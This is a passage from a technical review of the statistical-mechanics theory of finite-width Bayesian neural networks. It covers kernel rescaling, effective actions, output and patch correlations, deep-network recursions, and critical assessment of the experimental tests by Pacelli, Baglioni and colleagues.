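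Baglioni and colleagues (2024) started their runs from Gaussian weights of variance one. At λ = 1 this distribution is the prior, so the unconstrained directions begin close to equilibrium. That may be why they usually needed to discard only the first 5,000 configurations. They checked this default by eye and raised it where necessary.

Successive configurations are also nearly identical, so a long run contains far fewer independent samples than steps. In the runs they document in detail, Baglioni and colleagues made 50 million updates and recorded the test error every ten updates. To estimate the true statistical error, they grouped the measurements into blocks and computed the standard error from the block averages. This estimate grows with the block length until the blocks are effectively independent, and then levels off. If correlations lasted 5,000 measurements, for example, the 5 million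 measurements would be equivalent to only about 500 independent ones.

A finite step size causes a different kind of error, which longer runs do not remove. For a quadratic loss with curvature k, the sampler settles at variance

T / [k(1 − ηk/2)]

instead of T/k. A curvature of 200 is plausible for 1,000 overlapping images, and with η = 0.001 it makes the variance 11% too large. In terms of the network's outputs, the excess is about 0.11T, so it is 50 times larger at T = 0.5 than at T = 0.01. This agrees with what Baglioni and colleagues saw on MNIST, where the effect was negligible near T = 0.01 and large near T = 0.5. At the higher temperature, too large a step even pushed the measured error past the infinite-width limit. The measurements matched the theory only once the step was down to 0.0001.

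Baglioni and colleagues shrank the step until the data agreed with the theory. Stopping there would have been a poor procedure, but they also tried smaller steps, which changed nothing, and in one case extrapolated to η = 0 from three step sizes, with a consistent result. Baglioni and colleagues (2026) added an independent check with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves the weights with a simulated momentum and corrects for the finite step, so it has no bias from the step size. They still advise caution, because a run can look stationary for a very long time before it moves elsewhere, as happened with some of their deep networks.

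### Close to zero temperature

Pacelli and colleagues trained erf networks to separate the digits 0 and 1 in MNIST, and cars from planes in grey-scale CIFAR-10 images, labelling the two classes 0 and 1 in each task. They set both the temperature T and the step size to 0.001 and compared the test loss with the zero-temperature formula. Each point is an average over 450 configurations taken 10,000 steps apart, with error bars of one standard deviation.

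The measured loss followed the predicted curves at several training-set sizes. It increased with width when the label-kernel score s was below 1 and decreased when s was above 1.

The comparison has two weak points. The 450 samples span 4.5 million steps, only four or five times the estimated memory of the unconstrained directions. Pacelli and colleagues also give the settling time as 100,000 to a million steps in one place and about 5 million in another. The test loss fluctuates little because it averages over many directions, but the error bars may still understate the uncertainty.

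The other weak point is that T = 0.001 may not be close enough to zero. The zero-temperature score s divides the squared component of the labels along each eigenvector of K by the corresponding eigenvalue, so very small eigenvalues can dominate it. A positive temperature suppresses their contributions. With r = 1 and T = 0.001, an eigenvalue of 0.0001 contributes 121 times less to the equation for r than it would at T = 0. Pacelli and colleagues noticed that the numerical solution changes rapidly at small temperatures, and listed this as a likely reason for a small remaining mismatch, along with finite size, slow sampling and the step size.

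They also varied the precision λ of the readout weights, using 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and 500 MNIST images. As predicted, a larger λ reduced the test loss at every width, and at large λ the loss hardly depended on the width. The plots show only measurements, so they confirm the predicted trend but not the predicted values. The best networks correctly classified 86% of the CIFAR-10 test images (with 3,000 training images and λ = 1,000) and 99.9% of the MNIST images (with 1,000 training images).

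The formula for T = 0 is unreliable at such a large λ, because raising λ shrinks the kernel and the same temperature then smooths the fit more. Relative to the kernel at λ = 1, the effective temperature in the mean prediction is Tλ/r, which for large λ is about T√(λ/(αs₁)), where s₁ is the score at λ = 1. With αs₁ = 1, going from λ = 1 to λ = 1,000 raises the effective temperature from 0.001 to about 0.03. Some of the gain at large λ may therefore come from a smoother mean prediction, whereas the zero-temperature theory treats the mean prediction as constant in λ.

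### Several temperatures, loads and priors

Baglioni and colleagues (2024) removed this ambiguity by minimising the effective action numerically at the temperature of each experiment. They again used erf networks and the two image datasets, and set both precisions to 1 except when they varied one of them.

In one experiment they held the load at 1/4 and increased the width, so a network with 1,000 units received 250 training examples and one with 4,000 units received 1,000. This approaches the proportional limit, so a mismatch that comes only from finite size should shrink as the width grows. The predictions matched the measurements at three temperatures on both datasets. However, the correction at this load is moderate (the zero-temperature r is 0.89 for a score of 0.5 and 1.18 for a score of 2), so a theory without it would already be fairly close.

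The other main experiment fixed P at 1,000 and varied the width. It is more demanding at its narrow end because the load reaches 4 at 250 units, where the same two scores give r = 0.56 and 1.70. At every temperature, the measured error approached its infinite-width value from below on MNIST and from above on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, the curves of error against width for T = 0.03 and T = 0.1 cross, so the better temperature depends on the width. The effective action predicts this crossing. The infinite-width theory cannot, because its predictions at fixed P do not change with width. In the finite-width theory, the width affects both bias and variance at positive temperature, so the balance between them can shift. The lowest error on CIFAR-10 came at a positive temperature, so fitting the training labels as closely as possible was not the best choice. On MNIST, lowering the temperature always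 reduced the error within the range tested.

The narrowest networks deviated slightly from the theory. Baglioni and colleagues attribute this to finite size, which is reasonable because the theory is for large N. But P was fixed, so the narrowest networks also had the highest load, and this experiment alone is not enough to separate the two causes. Later evidence favours finite size, since Baglioni and colleagues (2026) found very good agreement at a load of 2.5 for one hidden layer of 200 units and 500 random Gaussian inputs, with both erf and ReLU.

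The 2024 experiments also varied the readout precision λ at T = 0.1 for three widths. As λ rose, the test error fell and the curves for the three widths moved closer together. The measurements followed quantitative predictions, unlike in the 2023 plots. The maps of test accuracy over both precisions contain only predictions.

### How much the agreement proves

Comparing the measured error with the predicted error tests all the approximations at once, including the Gaussian replacement, the neglect of exceptional dual vectors, the use of the formula at imaginary t, and the stationary-point evaluation. The comparisons cover only single-output networks on a few easy two-class tasks, and errors from different approximations could partly cancel.

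The test error is also not very sensitive to r. The earlier test input, with squared bias 0.285 and infinite-width variance 0.364, has an expected error of 0.285 + 0.364r at T = 0. If the true r is 0.71, a 10% error in r changes the test error by about 5%. Replacing the network's r by the factor for a Student's t process would change it by about 3% at s = 0.5 and 4% at s = 2, both at a load of 1. An experiment has to be accurate to about 1% to distinguish the two formulas on such an input. Measuring the mean and variance of the predictions separately would distinguish them better, because the squared bias does not depend on r at T = 0 and only makes the relative change in the test error smaller.

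None of these learning curves shows that the projected activation u is Gaussian, and because erf is nearly linear on small inputs, a poor Gaussian replacement could go unnoticed. One could test u directly, without any training, by drawing first-layer weights from the prior and computing u for a chosen dual vector.

Baglioni and colleagues (2026) came close to this by measuring the distribution of the ratio q = tᵀK̂t/tᵀKt under the prior, for erf and ReLU networks of several depths at a load of 1, with P between 50 and 500. With one hidden layer, q is the average of u²/V over the N units, so it follows the gamma law if u is Gaussian. The relevant values of q are far out in the tails, which plain sampling almost never reaches, so they used a series of biased distributions. The measured tails were asymmetric, as the gamma law requires, and far from the symmetric shape that a central limit theorem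 for q would suggest. Agreement was close but not exact, and the discrepancies grew with depth. Such a test covers only the chosen dual vectors.

The theory must also fail at very large loads, because the zero-temperature formula assumes an exact fit and a real network has finitely many weights. A network with 50 inputs and N hidden units has 51N weights, so it should not be able to fit arbitrary labels once P is well above 51N. When Pacelli and colleagues trained networks of different widths on 50-dimensional random inputs with random labels, the training loss depended on the load in the same way for all widths, even where the networks could no longer fit the data. For 784-pixel images, the same count gives a limit near a load of 785, far above the loads in the image experiments.

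The experiments also did not test the predictions on networks trained by ordinary gradient descent, which adds no noise. The weights then end at a single solution that depends on where they started, and Pacelli and colleagues point out that even at infinite width, gradient descent leads to a different kernel from the Bayesian one. Baglioni and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which Bayesian networks at low temperature generalise about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. That makes the predictions a useful guide for ordinary training.

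### Other groups and other tasks

Pacelli and Rotondo co-wrote all three papers that report direct tests. All three provide code, so others can repeat the experiments. Other groups have mostly studied instead whether one rescaling factor can describe what a hidden layer learns.

Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, sampled two-layer ReLU networks with 512 hidden units on sparse parity, where the label is the product of a few input coordinates. As the training set grew, the test error hardly improved until a critical size between 100 and 1,000 examples, then dropped abruptly. After the transition, a few hidden units had specialised in the relevant coordinates, while most stayed near the prior. The fixed infinite-width kernel gave only a smooth improvement.

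Göring and colleagues compared their networks with this kernel and with two theories of their own, but not with the effective action. They also divided the loss by P, so at a fixed noise level the temperature T, as defined here, grows with the training set. Their result therefore does not directly refute the effective action, but it indicates where a refutation should be possible, since the transition occurred at a load of at most about 2. A rescaled kernel keeps the eigenvectors of the original, so it cannot single out the relevant coordinates.

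In other theories, such as the one in *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024), the whole posterior kernel adapts to the training set. This need not contradict a rescaled kernel for the outputs, because the kernel of the activations is a separate object. The review *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) shows that kernel rescaling and kernel adaptation agree for a two-layer linear network with a scaled-down output. It describes rescaling as more natural for fully connected networks with standard scaling, and uses adaptation for regimes where networks outperform their Gaussian processes. Baglioni and colleagues (2026) also accept that on some tasks a network's bias may differ qualitatively from that of the rescaled kernel.

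## Several outputs and convolutional layers

In networks with one output and a fully connected hidden layer, r is a single number. Aiudi, Pacelli and colleagues (2023) point out in *Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning* that it appears only in the combination r/λ. An infinitely wide network with readout precision λ/r therefore makes the same predictions as the finite one, so finite width achieves nothing that a better choice of prior could not. If the network has several outputs or a convolutional layer, each hidden unit or filter contributes several projected activations instead of one, and r becomes a matrix, which can change the shape of the kernel.

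### Several outputs

A classifier for D classes usually has D outputs,

f_a(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ v_ai σ(hᵢ(x)),

which share the hidden units but have separate readout weights. Neal noticed in the 1990s that at infinite width these outputs become independent, so the network behaves like D separate networks. What the hidden layer learns for one class then has no effect on the others.

To see what changes at finite width, give each output its own dual vector t_a. Integrating out the readout weights of one hidden unit leaves exp(−½ Σ_a u_a²), with

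u_a = (1/√(λN)) Σ_μ t_aμ σ(h_μ).

The D projected activations come from the same P activations, so they are correlated. The Gaussian step replaces them with jointly Gaussian variables of covariance V_ab = t_aᵀK t_b/N, and the N units together give

φ(t) ≈ det(I + V)^(−N/2).

For D = 1 this is the earlier factor (1+V)^(−N/2).

The step needs a central limit theorem for vectors. Baglioni, Giambagli and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel shape renormalization explains output-output correlations in finite Bayesian one-hidden-layer networks*, call the justification of this step by Breuer-Major-type theorems heuristic. For a fixed number of outputs, however, the vector version requires little more than the scalar one. A random vector is Gaussian if every weighted sum of its components is Gaussian, and Σ_a c_a u_a is itself a projected activation, with dual vector Σ_a c_a t_a. The difficulties are therefore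 the same as in the scalar case: correlated images, dual vectors concentrated on a few examples, and imaginary t. The step is again exact for a linear network.

The scale q that multiplied the kernel in the gamma mixture is now a random D × D matrix. It follows a Wishart distribution, the matrix counterpart of the gamma law, which is the distribution of the average of N terms ggᵀ, where each g is a vector of D independent standard Gaussian variables. The stationary-point method selects one matrix R, and the covariance between output a on example μ and output b on example ν becomes R_ab K_μν. The action has the same structure as before:

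S(R) = Tr R − log det R + (1/N) log det(I + βR⊗K) + (1/N) yᵀ(R⊗K + T·I)⁻¹y.

Here y lists the labels of all D outputs, and R⊗K is the PD × PD matrix with entries R_ab K_μν. If N goes to infinity at fixed P, the minimum is at R = I and the outputs are independent.

At zero temperature the minimisation reduces to the scalar problem. Define a matrix of label-kernel scores, s_ab = y_aᵀK⁻¹y_b/P, where y_a holds the labels for output a. Setting the derivative of S to zero gives

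R² + (α − 1)R − αs = 0,

so R has the same eigenvectors as s, and each eigenvalue of R solves the earlier quadratic equation with the matching eigenvalue of s as its score.

For two outputs with s₁₁ = s₂₂ = 1, s₁₂ = −0.5 and α = 1, R is the matrix square root of s, which gives R₁₁ = R₂₂ = 0.97 and R₁₂ = −0.26. A separate network for each output would have a score of 1 and hence r = 1, so the scalar theory predicts no effect of width, whereas the shared hidden layer produces a negative correlation.

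A negative s₁₂ has a simple meaning, because

s₁₂ = [score of (y₁ + y₂) − score of (y₁ − y₂)]/4.

If the labels are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, y₁ + y₂ marks the two classes merged into one, and y₁ − y₂ separates them. The entry is negative if the merged class is easier to fit with the kernel than the difference between the two classes, as one would expect for cars and trucks.

At T = 0, R cancels from the mean prediction, just as r did, so each output keeps its infinite-width mean. The covariance of outputs a and b at a test input is R_ab(k₀ − kᵀK⁻¹k). In the example, the variance of f₁ − f₂, which decides between the two classes, is 2.45(k₀ − kᵀK⁻¹k), and the variance of f₁ + f₂ is 1.41(k₀ − kᵀK⁻¹k). At infinite width, both factors are 2. At positive temperature, R also changes the mean, because each eigenvector of R defines a combination of outputs with its own effective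 temperature.

### Measuring the correlations between outputs

The matrix R can be read off the weights directly. If v_a is the vector of N readout weights for output a, the theory predicts a posterior average of

⟨v_a·v_b⟩/N = R_ab/λ.

This is a more specific test than the learning curves for one output, which check r only through the test error.

Baglioni, Giambagli and colleagues sampled networks with noisy gradient descent for about 50 million steps, using 1,000 training examples, T = 0.01 and both precisions equal to 1. They trained on random Gaussian inputs, two or three MNIST digits, and two, four or all ten classes of grey-scale CIFAR-10. They normalised the images to mean zero and variance one, which makes erf behave less linearly and gives a harder test of the Gaussian replacement.

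The measured test errors agreed well with the predictions, except in the narrowest networks. To look for the cause, the experimenters randomly projected MNIST images to 144 or 784 dimensions. The relative discrepancy between measured and predicted errors fell as the width grew, and at fixed width it was much smaller with 784 input dimensions than with 144. The Breuer-Major conditions would suggest such a dependence on the input dimension.

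The readout weights also matched the theory quantitatively. With ten CIFAR-10 classes and a load of 0.1, the overlaps between different outputs were very small. At a load of 1, the overlaps among cars, ships and trucks were negative, with R_ab about −0.1 for each pair. With 1,000 hidden units, this is an overlap of about −100, compared with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 32 under the prior. The first-order formula for R, which at T = 0 is I + α(s − I), predicted test errors slightly less accurately but needs no iterative minimisation.

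The correlations seem to do little for accuracy. Baglioni, Giambagli and colleagues also trained ReLU networks with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and batch size. On CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, these networks did about as well as the best infinite-width kernel, and slightly worse on CIFAR-10 at a load of about 15. But on 1,600 synthetic examples with only 12 input dimensions, the infinite-width kernel overfitted and the trained networks did better. The theory does not cover this case, because it requires the input dimension to grow with the training set.

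### A convolutional hidden layer

A filter is the set of weights that one channel of a convolutional layer applies to every patch of an image. Suppose the layer has N filters and each image has n patches of M numbers. The pre-activation of filter a on patch i is hᵢᵃ(x) = w_a·xᵢ/√M, where w_a holds the filter's weights and xᵢ the numbers in the patch. The output is

f(x) = (1/√(Nn)) Σ_a Σᵢ v_ai σ(hᵢᵃ(x)).

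The number of filters now plays the part of the width, so the load is α = P/N.

Integrating out the readout weights of one filter leaves n projected activations, one per patch:

uᵢ = (1/√(λNn)) Σ_μ t_μ σ(hᵢ(x_μ)).

In the multi-output network, one set of activations is projected onto several dual vectors. Here several sets of activations, one from each patch, are projected onto the same dual vector. Aiudi and colleagues treat the uᵢ as jointly Gaussian, again citing a multivariate Breuer-Major theorem as a heuristic justification. Their covariances involve the patch kernels

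K^{ij}_μν = (1/λ) E[σ(hᵢ(x_μ)) σ(hⱼ(x_ν))],

which compare patch i of one image with patch j of another. The factor is again det(I + V)^(−N/2), now with V_ij = tᵀK^{ij}t/(Nn), and the kernel that determines the predictions is

K_R = (1/n) Σ_ij R_ij K^{ij}.

The n × n matrix R minimises the same kind of action as before, with K_R in place of R⊗K.

With infinitely many filters R is the identity, and only the terms with i = j survive. The network then compares each patch only with the patch at the same position in other images. A locally connected network, which looks at patches but has separate weights for each position, has exactly the same infinite-width kernel, so weight sharing makes no difference in that limit. At finite width the two architectures differ:

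| One hidden layer | Infinite-width kernel | Kernel at finite load |
|---|---|---|
| fully connected, one output | K | rK |
| fully connected, D outputs | K for each output, 0 between outputs | R_ab K between outputs a and b |
| locally connected | (1/n) Σᵢ K^{ii} | (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ K^{ii} |
| convolutional | (1/n) Σᵢ K^{ii} | (1/n) Σ_ij R_ij K^{ij} |

The derivation suits a few large patches better than the small filters of practical networks. The sums uᵢ involve correlations between patches, so the Breuer-Major conditions apply to the patch size M instead of the full input size. Aiudi and colleagues note that the input dimension should grow with P, and the stride (the step between neighbouring patches) should grow in proportion to the input dimension, so that the number of order parameters stays finite. Cutting a 28 × 28 image into four patches of 14 × 14 pixels gives a matrix R with 10 distinct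 entries. A 3 × 3 filter that visits all 784 positions would give 307,720 distinct entries, far too many for a stationary-point calculation with N in the hundreds.

### Two patches

The off-diagonal entries of R let a network recognise an object that has moved. Suppose each image has two patches, one blank and one showing an object. The training set contains P/2 objects, each shown in two images, once in each patch. Both images of an object have the same label, 1 or −1. The objects are orthogonal to one another. The function σ is odd, so blank patches produce no activation.

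The kernel entries between images of different objects are then zero. The two images of one object give a 2 × 2 block of K_R equal to (κ/2)R, where κ = (1/λ)E[σ(h)²]. Choosing λ so that κ = 2 makes the infinite-width kernel the identity, so the network treats an object on the left as unrelated to the same object on the right.

At T = 0 the eigenvectors of R are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The labels lie entirely along (1, 1), whose eigenvalue solves

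r² − (1 − α/2)r − α = 0,

while the eigenvalue for (1, −1) falls to 1 − α/2 (for α below 2). Now add one more object that appears in training only on the left, with label 1, and show it to the network on the right. The mean prediction is R₁₂/R₁₁:

| load α | R₁₁ | R₁₂ | prediction for the moved object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
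| 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

The correct answer is 1. At a load of 1 the expected test error is 1.03, compared with 2 for infinitely many filters. A locally connected network has no R₁₂, and in a fully connected one the two images have no overlap, so both predict 0 at every width. The convolutional network learns from the labels whether position matters. If the label changed sign whenever the object moved, R₁₂ would be −0.39 at α = 1, and if the labels of the two images were unrelated, R would stay at the identity.

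This is a stronger form of feature learning than rescaling a kernel, because the mean prediction depends on the number of filters even at T = 0. An infinite-width kernel with a different λ cannot reproduce this prediction.

### Experiments with convolutional networks

The evidence for patch-wise rescaling is weaker than the evidence for several outputs. Aiudi and colleagues could not measure R directly and did not compare measured test errors with numerical predictions. They looked for two indirect signs instead.

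One was a change in the empirical kernel of the hidden activations. They trained tanh networks at a load of 1 on random Gaussian inputs, with labels of 0 or 1 from a linear rule, and increased P and N together. In fully connected networks, the variance of the changes caused by training shrank like 1/N², as predicted. In convolutional networks it did not shrink. The training used Adam, so the experiment did not sample the posterior that the theory describes. The empirical kernel is also an imperfect indicator of R. In the two-patch example, each entry of the kernel changes only by order 1/N, although R is far from the identity.

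The other sign was in the test error. Aiudi and colleagues trained networks on 500 grey-scale 28 × 28 CIFAR-10 images of cars and planes. They sampled close to zero temperature with a large λ, which suppresses the variance and leaves mostly the bias. The patches did not overlap, and a patch covering the whole image gave a fully connected baseline.

The error of the fully connected network fell steadily with width and levelled off at a load of about 1, so the network performed best in the infinite-width limit. Networks with 14 × 14 or 7 × 7 filters had a lower error at finite width than in their infinite-width limit, and did best with around 50 filters, a load of 10. This improvement is consistent with the matrix R, whereas a single factor r cannot lower the bias at T = 0. The results do not test the values in R, and any other mechanism that adapts a convolutional network's kernel to the labels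 could produce the same pattern.

### Transfer and continual learning

The correlations between outputs suggest a way to describe transfer learning, in which a network reuses features from a source task with many examples on a target task with few. Ingrosso, Pacelli and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical mechanics of transfer learning in fully-connected networks in the proportional limit*, sample a source network from its posterior and then train a target network with the penalty (γ/2)|w_s − w_t|² on the difference between their first-layer weights. Setting γ = 0 means training from scratch, and a very large γ freezes the source features. To average over source networks, they use the replica method, a standard but non-rigorous technique that introduces several copies of the target network. The source and the copies play a role similar to several outputs, and a matrix of order parameters multiplies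 the kernels between them. At infinite width the entry that links source and target vanishes, so transfer has no effect.

In the experiments, the source task had 800 examples and the target task had 100. The two tasks differed by one class in each of two groups. The measured test losses followed the predicted curves. On handwritten characters, the loss fell steadily as γ increased and then levelled off, so freezing the features was best. On CIFAR-10 images, the smaller network did best at an intermediate γ. For the character task, the theory predicts that transfer lowers the loss by less than 2% once the width is about ten times the number of source examples.

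Continual learning means learning tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (Shan, Li and Sompolinsky, 2026) analyses two tasks that share a hidden layer but have separate readout weights, in the limit of a very strong penalty on changes to the hidden weights. Below a load of 1, the new readout weights can fit the second task on their own, so the network forgets nothing. Above 1, the hidden weights must change. Between 1 and a critical load α_c, the network still forgets nothing, but its test error on the second task diverges. Above α_c, that error is finite and the network partly forgets the first task.

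The critical load α_c is 1/γ_sim², where γ_sim measures how similar the two tasks are and equals 1 when they are identical. If the second task is MNIST with 5% of the pixels shuffled, γ_sim is 0.81 and the predicted α_c is 1.51. With 15% shuffled, the values are 0.56 and 3.19. Networks trained by gradient descent showed the same transitions, though Shan and colleagues describe the agreement as qualitative.

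## The first extension to deep networks, layer by layer

In a network with several hidden layers, only the first layer's pre-activations are Gaussian. The second layer's pre-activations depend on the first layer's random activations, so the one-layer calculation does not apply directly. Pacelli and colleagues therefore integrate out the weights one layer at a time, starting from the input. They conjecture that their one-layer result is exact, but they call the deep version approximate.

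### From one layer to the next

Let layer ℓ have N_ℓ units and load α_ℓ = P/N_ℓ, with the same weight precision λ in every layer. The first layer's pre-activations are exactly Gaussian with covariance C, independently for each unit. Unit i of the second layer receives

hᵢ⁽²⁾(x_μ) = (1/√N₁) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ σ(hⱼ⁽¹⁾(x_μ)).

These pre-activations now play the part that the outputs played before, so each second-layer unit i has its own vector tᵢ of P dual variables. Integrating out the weights leaves N₁ identical factors, one per first-layer unit. Each factor is the average of exp(−½ Σᵢ uᵢ²), where

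uᵢ = (1/√(λN₁)) Σ_μ t_iμ σ(h_μ)

and the index i runs over all N₂ units of the second layer. Everything up to this point is exact.

Pacelli and colleagues then make two assumptions. The Gaussian assumption is that the projected activations uᵢ are Gaussian. The independence assumption is that one can neglect correlations between different units of the second layer. The result is a mixture of Gaussians,

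p(h⁽²⁾) ≈ ∫ dr₁ ρ(r₁) Πᵢ 𝒩(hᵢ⁽²⁾; 0, r₁K(C)),

where ρ is the gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 2/N₁ from the one-layer theory. The units still share the random scale r₁, but given r₁ they are independent.

For a fixed r₁, this is the distribution of the first layer's pre-activations with r₁K(C) in place of C. The same step therefore gives the third layer the covariance r₂K(r₁K(C)), and we can repeat it layer by layer up to the output.

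### What the Breuer-Major theorems can support

The theorems can support the Gaussian assumption for one second-layer unit at a time, under the same restrictions on the data and the dual vector as before. But in higher layers the relevant correlations are those of the kernel of the layer below, and for ReLU these are larger than the correlations of the inputs. Two orthogonal inputs have pre-activations with correlation 1/π = 0.32 in the second layer and 0.49 in the third. The sum Σ_μ |C_μν|^m from the theorems' main condition then grows in proportion to P for every m. With 1,000 orthogonal inputs and m = 3, it is about 33 in the second layer. An odd activation function such as erf avoids this problem because it keeps orthogonal inputs orthogonal in the infinite-width kernel.

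Another difficulty is that the number of projected activations, N₂, grows with P, a case the theorems do not cover. In the theory for several outputs, each hidden unit contributes a fixed number of projected activations, so a vector version of the theorem is enough.

Theorems of this type do not support the independence assumption, because their sums run over training examples within one unit. The second-layer units all receive the same first-layer activations. Given those activations, the units are exactly independent, with covariance K̂₁, the empirical kernel of the first layer. Baglioni and colleagues (2026) base their later theory on this description of a network as a chain of random P × P matrices, each depending on the one below. The mixture formula replaces the random matrix K̂₁ with r₁K(C), in which only the number r₁ is random.

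The replacement adds no error if the vectors tᵢ are all multiples of one vector t, because then only tᵀK̂₁t matters. Otherwise it can be far off. For example, with N₁ = 1,000 and two second-layer units satisfying t₁ᵀKt₁ = t₂ᵀKt₂ = N₁ and t₁ᵀKt₂ = 0, the Gaussian assumption alone leads to the determinant formula for several outputs, which gives (2 · 2)^(−500), or e^(−693). The mixture formula gives (1 + 2)^(−500), or e^(−549).

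### The nested kernel and its action

Write K_R for the rescaled kernel. Repeating the step through all L layers gives the recursion

K_R⁽⁰⁾ = C,  K_R⁽ℓ⁾ = r_ℓ K(K_R⁽ℓ⁻¹⁾).

With every r_ℓ = 1 this is the infinite-width recursion. At finite load, each rescaling factor except the last sits inside the non-linear function K of the next layer. The partition function becomes an integral over 2L variables, a pair V_ℓ and r_ℓ for each layer, of e^(−(N_L/2)S) with

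S = Σ_ℓ (N_ℓ/N_L) [−V_ℓ r_ℓ + log(1+V_ℓ)] + (1/N_L) log det(I + βK_R⁽ᴸ⁾) + (1/N_L) yᵀ(K_R⁽ᴸ⁾ + T·I)⁻¹y.

The stationary point again has r_ℓ = 1/(1+V_ℓ), so L unknowns remain. The predictions are those of a Gaussian process with kernel K_R⁽ᴸ⁾.

The table shows how a factor r₁ affects a network with two hidden layers, for the earlier pair of inputs (C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1, C₁₂ = 0.5) and λ = r₂ = 1. Each cell gives the output variance, which is the same for both inputs, followed by the correlation between the two outputs.

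| r₁ | erf | ReLU | sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.205, 0.459 | 0.125, 0.684 | 1, 0.216 |
| 1 | 0.320, 0.450 | 0.250, 0.684 | 1, 0.216 |
| 2 | 0.451, 0.435 | 0.500, 0.684 | 1, 0.216 |

For erf, r₁ changes the correlation as well as the variance, so it changes the shape of the kernel. If the network trains only on the first input, with label 1 and T = 0, its mean prediction at the second input equals the correlation in the table. This mean therefore depends on the width, which cannot happen with one hidden layer and one output.

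Pacelli and colleagues conclude that raising the readout precision should still reduce the test error at every width, because the variance goes to zero, but that networks of different widths may end up with different errors because their biases differ. The paper also states that the bias does not depend on the readout precision. This is true for ReLU, but the action implies that it is false for erf, because at T = 0 a higher readout precision increases the weight of the label term in the equation for r₁, which changes r₁ and therefore the bias.

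Solving for the factors is harder than with one layer, because each trial value of r₁ requires recomputing the kernel of every layer above. In 2023 Pacelli and colleagues were still working on an efficient routine, so their experiments on deep networks tested trends instead of predicted values.

### Linear, ReLU and sign networks

The recursion simplifies when K responds to a change of scale in a simple way. For linear and ReLU networks, multiplying the input covariance by a positive number multiplies the kernel by the same number. All the factors can then move to the front:

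K_R⁽ᴸ⁾ = R · K⁽ᴸ⁾, with R = r₁r₂⋯r_L.

At T = 0 the stationary point satisfies

1 − r_ℓ = α_ℓ (1 − s_L/R), where s_L = yᵀ(K⁽ᴸ⁾)⁻¹y/P

is the label-kernel score of the deep kernel. Narrower layers have factors further from 1, and the order of the layers does not matter. If all widths are equal, so are all the factors. At α = 1 the solution is R = s_L^(L/(L+1)), so a score of 0.5 gives R = 0.71 for one layer, 0.63 for two and 0.56 for five. A deeper network thus moves closer to R = s_L, the scale that suits the labels best, because it can spread the change over more layers and each layer has to move less far from its prior.

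For small loads R ≈ 1 + Lα(s_L − 1), so, as with one layer, a finite ReLU network should beat its infinite-width limit if s_L is below 1. The effect grows with depth, but so does s_L when λ = 1. Each ReLU layer then halves the variance of the pre-activations, which alone doubles s_L. The correlations between inputs also approach 1, which leaves K⁽ᴸ⁾ with very small eigenvalues. As Pacelli and colleagues note, s_L therefore grows without bound, and beyond some depth the infinitely wide network should always do better.

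They also solved the ReLU equation numerically and found that r approaches 1 at every load once there are about 30 layers. From this they inferred that very deep networks return to the infinite-width kernel theory. However, the product R = r^L need not tend to 1 when r does. If s_L stays fixed as r tends to 1, the equation forces R to tend to s_L. The limit is still a kernel theory, but the scale of its kernel depends on the labels. Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, had already found this pattern in linear networks, where the factor for one layer tends to 1 and the product tends to a different finite number.

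The sign function discards the scale of its input, so K(rC) = K(C) and the factors r₁ to r_{L−1} drop out of the kernel. They remain only in the prior terms r − 1 − log r, which are smallest at r = 1. The last factor r_L solves the one-layer quadratic equation with s_L as the score. According to this theory, a deep sign network behaves like a one-hidden-layer network with kernel K⁽ᴸ⁾, and the widths of its lower layers have no effect.

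### Li and Sompolinsky's recipe for ReLU

Li and Sompolinsky integrate out the weights in the opposite direction, from the readout back to the input. For linear networks, each step is exact in the proportional limit. Integrating out a layer replaces its empirical kernel with that of the layer below, multiplied by a scalar.

With a non-linear σ, this procedure stops after one step. Even if the first step works approximately, it leaves the exponent −½ r tᵀK(K̂)t, where K̂ is the empirical kernel of the layer below. In a linear network, K(K̂) is proportional to K̂, which is a sum over units, so the exponential splits into one factor per unit. A non-linear K acts on the entries of K̂ after the sum, so the exponential no longer splits this way. Pacelli and colleagues therefore start from the input, and report that they could not derive their result by going backwards.

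For ReLU networks, Li and Sompolinsky proposed keeping the equations of the linear theory but replacing the linear kernel with the infinite-width ReLU kernel. They justified this by noting that the ReLU kernel of one layer is proportional to the overall size of the kernel below, as in a linear network. They presented the substitution as an ansatz and tested it on sampled networks. With one hidden layer, it agreed well with the measured bias and variance, even at loads near 10. It failed for very narrow networks with few input dimensions, where the number of weights approaches the number of training examples and the measured error has a peak that the formula does not predict.

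With more layers, the agreement was reasonable for depths of one to five and much better than for the infinite-width theory, but it broke down for deeper networks. Li and Sompolinsky had reason to expect this breakdown, because in an infinitely wide non-linear network the kernel gradually loses information about the inputs as depth increases, until even its shape no longer depends on them. They argue that at finite width the kernel's shape should therefore change as well as its size.

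The recursion of Pacelli and colleagues reproduces this recipe when all layers have the same width, because the factors form a product. It does not reproduce the recipe for other activation functions, and they conclude that simply swapping the kernel is wrong in general. They also wanted to correct the ReLU recipe at every layer for the non-zero mean of ReLU. Baglioni and colleagues (2026) argue that this correction vanishes, and they apply the argument layer by layer, which leaves the original recipe intact.

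### The verdict of 2026

Baglioni and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Pacelli and Rotondo, say that neither Li and Sompolinsky nor Pacelli and colleagues gave convincing arguments that a similar reduction to a few variables holds for more than one hidden layer with a general activation function. They replace the nested recursion with their Equivalent Wishart Ansatz, the assumption that kernel fluctuations in a non-linear network act like those in a linear one. The resulting theory multiplies K⁽ᴸ⁾ by the product of all the factors for every σ, as the recipe does for ReLU.

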